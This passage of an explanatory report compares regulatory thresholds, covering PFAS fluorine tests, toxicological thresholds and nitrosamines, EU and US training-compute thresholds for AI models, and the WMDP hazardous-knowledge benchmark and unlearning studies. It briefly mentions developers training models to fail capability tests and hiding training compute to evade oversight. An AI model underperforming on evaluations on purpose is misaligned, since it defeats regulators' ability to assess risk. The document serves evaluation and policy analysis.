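False alarms are common too. Chemists tested 57 samples of paper and pulp intended for food packaging, collected between 2021 and 2023, for 23 named PFAS. They also measured total fluorine and extractable organic fluorine in 20 of the samples. Total fluorine ranged from 7 to 131 ppm and was highest in paper made of new fibre, in which they detected none of the 23 PFAS. All 35 samples of recycled paper and pulp contained at least a trace of some of the 23, but their combined concentration never exceeded 0.53 ppb, far below the EU's limits.

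| Material | Total fluorine (ppm) | Any of the 23 PFAS detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp from new fibre | 7 to 56 | No |
| Paper from new fibre | 31 to 131 | No |
| Recycled paper | 29 to 84 | Yes, in every sample |
| Recycled pulp | 63 | Yes, in every sample |

The 23 PFAS accounted for less than three millionths of the total fluorine on average, and the chemists found no relationship between PFAS levels and total fluorine. Total fluorine was therefore no use as a test for those substances in this kind of material. A rule that presumed deliberate PFAS use above 50 ppm total fluorine would have flagged some new-fibre paper while passing some recycled paper that contained traces of PFAS.

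The chemists measured extractable organic fluorine to estimate how much PFAS the targeted analysis had missed. It was below the detection limit of 30 ppb in every sample, including those in which targeted analysis had found PFAS. This suggests that most of the fluorine was mineral, although the methanol might also have failed to extract fluorinated polymers from the paper. Thirty ppb of fluorine corresponds to about 44 ppb of PFOA, so a sample could exceed the EU's limit for one PFAS without any extractable organic fluorine being detected.

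Measuring organic fluorine still produces some false alarms, because many organic compounds contain fluorine without being PFAS. Under the definition many American states use, a PFAS must have at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. Sobelman and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 100 fluorinated pesticides, of which 66 meet that definition. The rest would also raise an organic fluorine reading. Compounds like these matter more in soil and water than in packaging. In one analysis they cite, drugs and pesticides accounted for about 22% of the fluorinated mass in sewage sludge.

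A regulator's false alarm can force a manufacturer to stop selling a product for months while it disputes the result. Sobelman and colleagues therefore advise companies to test several samples of each product, and to repeat the tests regularly because suppliers and processes change.

### Whether laboratories agree

For a limit to work, laboratories must also get similar readings from the same material. *Proficiency Test Final Report AQA 25-18 TF and PFAS in Packaging Materials* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a 2025 test in which the National Measurement Institute sent pieces of the same cardboard to laboratories in several countries. Nine laboratories reported its total fluorine. After excluding outliers, the institute calculated a consensus of 72 ± 11 ppm.

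Six of the nine laboratories reported between 63 and 81 ppm. The other three reported 42 ppm, 22.2 ppm and less than 0.14 ppm, so a third would have put this cardboard below the EU limit of 50 ppm. The institute told the laboratory with the lowest result to review its method, and the one that reported 42 ppm was still validating its own. Training and repetition can fix these problems. But the institute's standard was also fairly generous, accepting any result within 40% of the consensus, or from about 43 to 101 ppm. A laboratory could meet that standard and still clear cardboard with 44% more fluorine than the limit.

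Uneven fluorine in the cardboard may explain some of the spread in results. One laboratory found most of the fluorine in the white part of the board and no measurable amount in the brown part. It burned only 10 to 30 milligrams at a time, so its reading depended on how much of each part was in the sample. The institute had tested its samples for uniformity, but its own measurement of 87 ppm was also noticeably above the consensus.

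Targeted analysis also had problems. The cardboard with the added PFAS contained 25.3 ppb of one of them, PFBA, just over the EU limit. Four laboratories reported at least 25 ppb and eight reported less, excluding one whose results were about a thousand times too high, possibly because it used the wrong units. Laboratories will always disagree on a case this close to the limit. The result for another substance, PFDoA, is more worrying, because the laboratories' consensus was 8.2 ppb, little more than half of the 15 ppb in the sample.

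When most laboratories make the same error, their results agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The institute discovered the PFDoA shortfall only because it knew how much it had added. AI evaluators could use the same method by training a known skill into a model and checking whether their tests detect it.

### The threshold of toxicological concern

Regulators can use fluorine limits to decide which products to suspect. When food contains traces of untested substances, they more often have to decide which ones to ignore. Munro and colleagues (1996) proposed a way to do this based on animal studies of 613 substances. For each substance they took the lowest no-observed-effect level, the dose at which a study found no effect. If the study was short, they divided the dose by three to allow for effects that might appear only after longer exposure.

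They then sorted the substances into three structural classes, using a decision tree of 33 questions that Cramer, Ford and Hall published in 1978. Class I contains simple structures that the body handles easily. Class III contains structures that suggest toxicity or give no strong reason to presume safety, and class II falls in between. For each class, Munro and colleagues estimated the fifth percentile of the no-effect doses. They multiplied that dose by a body weight of 60 kilograms and divided by 100, to allow a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people.

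| Class | Substances | Fifth percentile (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Threshold (micrograms per person per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 137 | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| II | 28 | 0.91 | 540 |
| III | 448 | 0.15 | 90 |

For class III, for example, 0.15 milligrams times 60 is 9 milligrams, and a hundredth of that is 90 micrograms. A regulator can accept a substance with a class III structure without commissioning animal tests if people take in less than 90 micrograms of it a day.

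About 22 of the 448 substances in class III have no-effect doses below the fifth percentile, and the factor of 100 is there partly to cover them. A substance ten times as toxic as one at the fifth percentile still has a tenfold margin at the threshold of 90 micrograms a day. For a substance a thousand times as toxic, that threshold is ten times the dose that had no effect in animals. The method therefore depends on how much more toxic the most toxic substances are than the rest of the class, which is another form of the problem of unequal potency.

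Later data have mostly supported the thresholds. *Thresholds of Toxicological Concern for cosmetics-related substances* (Yang and colleagues, 2017) compiled no-effect doses for 552 chemicals, and these alone gave higher thresholds for classes I and III than Munro and colleagues had found. Combining the two collections gave 966 substances and thresholds equivalent to about 2,760, 370 and 140 micrograms a day for classes I, II and III. Only the class II threshold fell, by about a third. This isn't surprising, because the original class II set had only 28 substances, so its fifth percentile depended on one or two of them and on the shape of the fitted curve.

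This evidence is limited because it compares animal results with other animal results, and any effect that the standard studies don't test for would be missing from both collections.

### Exclusions and the nitrosamines

Some groups of chemicals are so potent that even a very cautious general threshold would not protect people from them. Kroes and colleagues (2004), in *Structure-based thresholds of toxicological concern (TTC)*, proposed a limit of 0.15 micrograms a day for substances whose structure suggests that they damage DNA. They excluded aflatoxin-like, azoxy and N-nitroso compounds from this limit because too many of these compounds could carry an unacceptable cancer risk below it. EFSA's 2019 guidance keeps these exclusions and adds others, including substances that build up in the body.

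PFOA shows why accumulation matters. Its structure puts it in class III, which has a threshold of 90 micrograms a day. EFSA's tolerable intake for PFOA and three other PFAS combined is about 38 nanograms a day, some 2,400 times lower. An assessor who applied the class threshold without checking the exclusions would clear doses far above EFSA's limit.

In 2018 the exclusion of N-nitroso compounds mattered for medicines that millions of people were taking. That summer, regulators in Europe and the United States announced recalls of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after tests found the N-nitroso compound NDMA in supplies from a Chinese manufacturer. NDMA causes cancer in animals and probably in people. It was a by-product of a production process the manufacturer had adopted in 2012.

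Drug regulators set a limit for NDMA from its own potency. In rats, a daily dose of about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram gives tumours to half the animals that would otherwise have had none. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a dose 50,000 times smaller carries a risk of one in 100,000. For a patient weighing 50 kilograms, that is

0.096 mg × 50 ÷ 50,000 = 0.000096 mg, or 96 nanograms a day.

The general limit for DNA-damaging impurities in medicines is 1,500 nanograms a day, about 16 times the limit based on NDMA's potency. The threshold for class III, where the decision tree puts N-nitroso compounds, is 90,000 nanograms a day. Some of the recalled tablets contained more than 15,000 nanograms of NDMA, which is over 150 times the potency-based limit but about a sixth of the class III threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of valsartan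 from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer.

The exclusion was therefore right, but it had not prevented the contamination. International guidelines for medicines had excluded N-nitroso compounds from the general limit since 2014, yet the contaminated valsartan stayed on sale until 2018. Routine purity tests did not detect NDMA, and nobody had run a specific test for it because nobody expected the process to produce it. Regulators can apply an exclusion only to a substance that somebody has identified or suspects, so a class threshold with exclusions gives no more protection against an unknown impurity than one without them.

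Regulators responded with a component-level audit. They asked manufacturers to review their products for ways that nitrosamines, the family that includes NDMA, might form, and to test wherever they found a risk. The reviews turned up many more nitrosamines, most of them without cancer studies of their own, so in 2023 regulators went back to setting limits by class. They sorted nitrosamines into five narrower classes, using structural features that affect potency. The American limits range from 26.5 nanograms a day for the most potent class to 1,500 for the least potent. Dividing nitrosamines this way became possible only after chemists had worked out which features matter.

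### Whether to regulate by class

The main argument for regulating PFAS as a class is that companies otherwise replace a banned substance with an untested relative. For example, DuPont replaced PFOA in some of its manufacturing with GenX chemicals, a group of PFAS that also damaged the livers of laboratory animals. In *A Systematic Workflow for Compliance Testing of Emerging International Classwide Restrictions*, Vestergren, Appelblom and colleagues (2024) describe a proposal by five European countries to restrict most uses of more than 10,000 PFAS. They say that this and similar laws elsewhere aim to end the deliberate use of all PFAS and so avoid this "regrettable substitution".

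Regulating one substance at a time makes a harmful replacement likely even when each replacement is probably harmless. Suppose each replacement has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a company uses three in succession. The chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With PFAS, the mistake is also hard to undo because the substance stays in the environment long after the company stops using it.

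Manufacturers object that PFAS differ too much in toxicity for one rule to make sense. PFOA dissolves in water and stays in human blood for years, while PTFE is a solid polymer whose molecules are generally too large for the body to absorb. Fluoxetine (Prozac), which is prescribed as an antidepressant, also meets some definitions of a PFAS. Sobelman and colleagues add that there is no single definition of PFAS, so a compound may be classed as one under some laws but not others.

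The objection is sound as far as toxicity goes. The EU regulation refers only to the identified health effects of "some PFAS". But its preamble justifies treating PFAS as a class largely on the grounds of persistence, stating that every PFAS within its scope either lasts a very long time in the environment or breaks down into another PFAS that does. Evidence that a particular PFAS is less toxic than PFOA doesn't rebut this argument. If a substance hardly breaks down, continued use raises the amount in the environment, and exposure that is harmless now may become harmful. PTFE supports the manufacturers' case less than it first appears to, because making it has involved smaller PFAS, including PFOA, that escape into water and air.

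A class rule is easier to defend when the members share the property that makes them dangerous, and when companies can switch between members faster than toxicologists can test them. Both conditions hold reasonably well for PFAS in food packaging, where substitutes without fluorine exist and a false alarm usually does financial harm rather than endangering lives. They hold less well for medicines, where a ban on every fluorinated compound would take away treatments that work. A class rule can also allow exceptions. Washington's presumption lets a manufacturer show where the fluorine came from, and a substance's own limit replaces its nitrosamine category limit when good cancer data exist. In both cases the class rule applies by default, and whoever wants an exception has to produce the evidence.

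## Training compute as a threshold for capability

Lawmakers have also set thresholds that sort AI models into classes, and the main ones use training compute. Compute does not measure dangerous skills directly, so a compute threshold works only as well as the amount of training predicts what a model can do.

### Counting the operations

A developer can calculate training compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the peak number of operations each can perform per second, the length of training in seconds, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta trained the language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. Each has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of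 that peak, within the usual range of 20% to 60%, the chips would together perform about 5.7 × 10²³ operations a day.

The design method needs only the number of parameters, N, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, D, which are the word fragments in the training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

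C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At the daily rate above, this would take about 67 days. A more detailed count, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple rule is only about 6% too low. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.

The two methods usually agree fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had enough data to apply both to 23 models, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The difference matters mainly near a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 10²⁵, the hardware method might give 1.2 × 10²⁵ for a model and the design method 0.8 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean, 0.98 × 10²⁵, which puts the model just below the threshold.

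Larger disagreements arise over which operations to count. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, 540 times as many as training on the result, so a count that left out the search would miss more than 99% of the operations. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They argue that later phases are usually small and hard to track. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, would count all operations that update the final model's parameters, along with those that depend on the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's search.

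Even this definition leaves hard cases. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the training compute of the result could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, though they acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute.

### Article 51 and the American threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report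 serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Pointing to safeguards is generally not enough, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. The provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts its evidence. Washington State's fluorine presumption works in much the same way.

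The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, and the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

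Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold as needed to keep up with the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no deadline. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April 2026, however, the Commission's answers still gave the threshold as "currently" 10²⁵, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments of July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Secondary reports conflict on whether the Commission has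 designated any model below the threshold. The Commission's own answers describe its power to do so but name no model.

American instruments have used a threshold ten times higher.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties apply; Commission able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
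| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | Public reports on models, and a published safety framework from the largest developers | Took effect in January 2026 |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds represents about 20 months of growth. Penalties under the European rule have also become stronger. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

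### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models. Their main evidence is the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more compute to train them. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. Models that predict better usually also perform better on practical tasks, and someone who misuses a more capable model can do more damage.

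Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, which a developer can lower by training the model to fail the test. With a given training method, a developer can reduce compute only by training less, which makes the model weaker.

Before a model exists, its developer knows roughly how much compute training will use. Erben and colleagues think the developer can usually be certain of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run. A regulator can then prepare its evaluations, and the developer can secure its systems before there is a model to steal. Compute has this advantage over capability as an early trigger because nobody can test a model's skills before it is trained.

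Small organisations also tend to fall below compute thresholds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. These costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

Finally, outsiders can check a developer's figure. Regulators could compare estimates from the two counting methods, or ask a cloud company how many chips a customer used and for how long, which would not reveal the model's design. But these checks are better at catching large lies than small ones, because even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. A developer that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ could easily escape notice. About three quarters of data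 centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments to obtain the records.

### Choosing how many models to examine

Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but don't think it can reliably track a fixed level of ability over time. They would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. They argue that a threshold of 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

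By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide a range to be useful for planning. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

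The number of models above the threshold matters because evaluators are scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If a thorough evaluation took four people three months, and the staff did nothing else, they could examine 36 models a year.

Picking the top 10 or 20 models is a reasonable way to allocate that time, but it does not separate dangerous models from safe ones. If a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack when it was among the ten best, it can still do so after 20 better models appear. Whether it remains as dangerous depends on how much defences have improved.

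Erben and colleagues see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, since developers can reach the same ability with less compute, and improved defences and a shortage of evaluators as reasons to raise it. They favour raising it and relying on other regulatory powers to deal with dangerous abilities that spread to smaller models. That position is defensible only if regulators use those powers.

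### Where compute and capability come apart

Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ three years later, a quarter of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The threshold would then cover the early models with that ability but miss later models that can do the same thing.

Erben and colleagues report that training compute has some value for predicting performance over many tasks combined, but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by training it further on high-quality synthetic data (text generated by other models). This took only about 2% as much compute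 as the model's earlier training. The small models did not gain the broad reasoning ability of large ones, but a hazard may depend on a single skill.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction, prediction with capability, and capability with risk. Even if each of these correlations is fairly strong, the correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker. If each were 0.8, and compute affected risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk could be as low as 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

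#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model benefits from the compute used to train and run the large one. Under the Commission's rules, a provider has to count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are not public, but not the compute used to train the model that generated them.

For example, suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model takes six operations per parameter per token, or 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The total is about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. If the text were already public, only the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP for training would count. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama would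 not count in either case.

There is a practical reason to leave a large model's training compute out of the count for a small model that learned from it. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to calculate how much of the large model's training contributes to the small model's abilities. If regulators counted all of that compute, a developer who generated a few thousand sentences with a large model would exceed the threshold. But leaving it out makes the count least informative for small models that have learned from much larger ones.

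#### Reasoning at inference time

Inference is the use of a model after training. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before they answer, which takes more compute at inference and often gives better results. Two users can therefore get quite different performance from the same model depending on how long they let it work, even though its training compute is the same for both.

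Some of the improvement comes from a further round of training that teaches the model to reason. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the first phase, with disproportionately large gains. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements in general can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that basis, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform some tasks as well as one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

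Two OpenAI models released in 2025 show that a model trained with less compute can be more capable, even among the largest developers' models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, but GPT-5 was generally more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into training GPT-5 to reason and less into pre-training. Epoch expected the company to return to larger training runs, so the reversal may have been temporary, and both models were probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. But a threshold set between their compute totals would have covered only GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

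#### Narrow models and hazardous data

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines favour compute partly because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure. That figure depends on the amount of training text but not on its subject, so a trillion tokens of fiction count the same as a trillion tokens of hazardous technical material.

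A specialised model can therefore be far below the threshold. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of specialist data takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU figure. The Commission might not be able to designate such a model either, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and say that other laws partly address this. Executive Order 14110 addressed it more directly by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the model in this example would have been below that threshold too.

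Training an existing model further takes even less compute. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of this further training, which taught the model to prefer more useful answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. It raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. A similar amount of training on hazardous documents might improve one dangerous skill without noticeably changing the average.

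Such a change would not trigger the EU's rule for modified models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 25,000 times the compute required for the Tülu stage. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet this criterion and that the criterion is meant mainly for the future.

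### Hooker's objection

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler defend the thresholds, though they too call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reply that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose. Like Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, they want compute to trigger scrutiny, not to determine which safeguards a developer needs. They add that a developer should be able to drop any early precautions that prove unnecessary.

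The reply works well for large models that turn out to be harmless. Their developers pay for an evaluation and perhaps take some temporary precautions, and the evaluation corrects the false alarm. It works less well for dangerous small models, which may in effect be treated as safe because they fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler assume that models below the threshold are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. This was easier to believe in 2024, before reasoning models and distillation made small models much more capable.

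The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold only partly solves the problem, because providers of those models are not expected to notify the Commission. The Commission or its scientific panel would first have to discover that a model deserved attention. They could do this by running a short set of tests on widely used small models or by checking a random sample. Without such checks, the Commission will tend to designate only models whose abilities are already well known.

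### Reach and high-impact capability

Regulators could instead look at how many people use a model. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that under the AI Act systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. An annex to the Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach and compute are both among the criteria for designation.

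Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as errors in a system that many companies rely on, but a poor one for weapons or cyberattacks, where a single capable user may be enough to cause the harm. Developers also don't know a model's reach before release, and if they publish its weights, they may never learn how many people run it.

High-impact capability is closer than compute to what regulators want to know, and Article 51 uses compute only as grounds for presuming it. But a model qualifies by matching the most advanced models, so as they improve, an older model could stop qualifying without becoming any less dangerous.

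Another option is effective compute, which adjusts the count for better algorithms. If a new method needs only a quarter of the compute for the same result, a model trained with it using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than the raw count, but harder to measure. To find out how much compute a method saves at the scale of the largest models, researchers would have to train such models with and without it, which Erben and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive. The savings could also differ from one skill to another.

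Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. If a regulator reviews any model that exceeds either the compute or the capability threshold, the capability test can catch a small model that the compute threshold misses. If a model has to exceed both, adding the test will mean fewer false alarms, but the regulator will miss more of the dangerous models. The first arrangement protects people better, but it requires testers to examine models below the compute threshold, with tests cheap enough to run on many of them.

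## Question sets as a measure of hazardous knowledge

A regulator who wants to check many small models for dangerous abilities needs a cheap test. Multiple-choice questions are among the cheapest, because a computer can put thousands of them to a model and mark the answers without human help. The best-known set on hazardous subjects is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which a consortium of academics and technical consultants released in March 2024. The models the consortium tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, uses them to compare methods for making a model forget hazardous material.

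### How experts wrote the questions

A public test of dangerous knowledge would give attackers that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by asking about closely related knowledge. Its threat models set out the stages an attacker would have to go through, and specialists then wrote questions that someone might face at each stage. Some questions concern a precursor, such as published research that a more dangerous project would build on. Others concern a neighbouring topic, close to what the experts thought too sensitive to publish, or one component of something larger. The specialists mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, because the questions were also meant to help researchers choose what a model should forget.

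At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question solely for sensitive content. Lawyers then checked the set against American export controls. The work cost more than $200,000, or roughly $55 a question.

The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announced the first release, which had 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668. The same model scores slightly differently on the two versions. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, got 65.5% of the biology questions right in the first and 63.7% in the second.

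More than half of the current questions are about computer security, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects that subject. Researchers usually report a separate score for each subject, but each of those scores is also an average. Of the 1,987 security questions, 1,242 deal with finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage of many attacks. Only 20 deal with gathering information about a target, so getting all of them wrong would lower a model's security score by about one percentage point.

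WMDP is a proxy because it uses a model's answers to estimate knowledge that its questions don't cover. Li and colleagues checked this estimate with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. They tested Zephyr-7B on both the public and the withheld questions, before and after making it forget hazardous biology, and its accuracy on the two sets was similar each time. This is encouraging but thin evidence. With only 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by eight or nine points. The same project also produced both sets in the same format, so a flaw in the format would affect both. Like the comparisons of animal studies behind the threshold of toxicological concern, the check can't detect what both sides of the comparison miss. It also doesn't show that a model with a low score is less useful to an attacker.

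### What a four-choice score means

Every question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 82.2% on biology and 55.3% on computer security. By this formula, it could answer about 76% of the biology questions and 40% of the security questions without guessing. The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all four options. This assumption is often wrong. A model that can always rule out two options but can't choose between the others scores 50% on average, the same as one that can answer a third of the questions and guesses on the rest.

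The evaluators count as the model's answer whichever letter, A, B, C or D, it gives the highest probability. This produces an answer even from a model that would refuse to discuss the subject in conversation.

The number of questions determines how far a guessing model is likely to stray from 25%.

| Subject | Questions | Share of the set | Range covering 95% of guessing models |
|---|---|---|---|
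| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | 22.6% to 27.4% |
| Computer security | 1,987 | 54% | 23.1% to 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | 20.8% to 29.2% |

A score of 30% on the biology questions is well outside the range that guessing would produce, so a model with that score still has some information about the answers. Papers on forgetting often describe scores around 30% as near chance.

Li and colleagues think a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. On this view, WMDP is better suited to clearing models than to proving them dangerous. But a low score can clear a model only if the score measures knowledge and an attacker needs the model to have that knowledge.

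### Answers without knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The formula above would estimate that someone using this rule knows 28% of the answers, although they could use it without knowing any biology or reading the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch to test whether removing hazardous documents from the training data would prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge. To save computing time, they trained their comparison model on the unfiltered data only until it scored 50% on the public questions, four percentage points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. The model may well have learned a good deal of biology, but that score is not enough to establish it.

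The experts who checked WMDP had little chance of noticing this flaw, because a correct answer that is longer than the others looks unremarkable in any one question. The pattern appears only in a count across the whole set, so in this case a single overall figure revealed a defect that checking the questions one by one had missed.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology questions. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and dropped each question that all three answered correctly. This removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%, and left 868. Three models guessing independently would all be right about once in 64 times, which would account for only 20 of the 405. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so luck may explain somewhat more, but most of the dropped questions probably had options that hinted at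 the answer. They weren't necessarily all badly written, since a model that knows the subject can sometimes infer the question from the options.

The second version is a fill-in test with 1,076 questions. The model sees each question without the answer options, so it can't compare them. The evaluators calculate how likely the model is to continue with each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most likely answer as the model's choice. This version leaves out questions that make sense only when all the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

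Models trained on filtered data scored at chance level on the fill-in version. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried altering the filtered models' internal signals to draw out right answers. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in version. They suspect that the alterations taught the models general tricks for choosing among options.

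A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to rewrite biology papers so that the facts were wrong, then added the rewritten papers to the training data, hoping to reduce their filtered models' knowledge further. Scores often went up instead. If the rewriting is done properly, false statements can't teach a model true ones, so they suggest that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

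The fill-in test can also mislead, because a model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the question-writer's wording. An evaluator who wants to rule out hazardous knowledge should give the model both tests and rely on the higher score. This makes false alarms more likely, since cues may inflate the multiple-choice score, but it reduces the risk of missing real knowledge.

Answer keys can also be wrong. If 5% of the keyed answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score only about 95%. An auditor could estimate the error rate by rechecking a random sample. If 10 of 200 sampled answers were wrong, the overall rate would probably be between about 2% and 8%. That uncertainty hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but it makes rankings of the top-scoring models almost meaningless.

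### Hazardous knowledge or general ability

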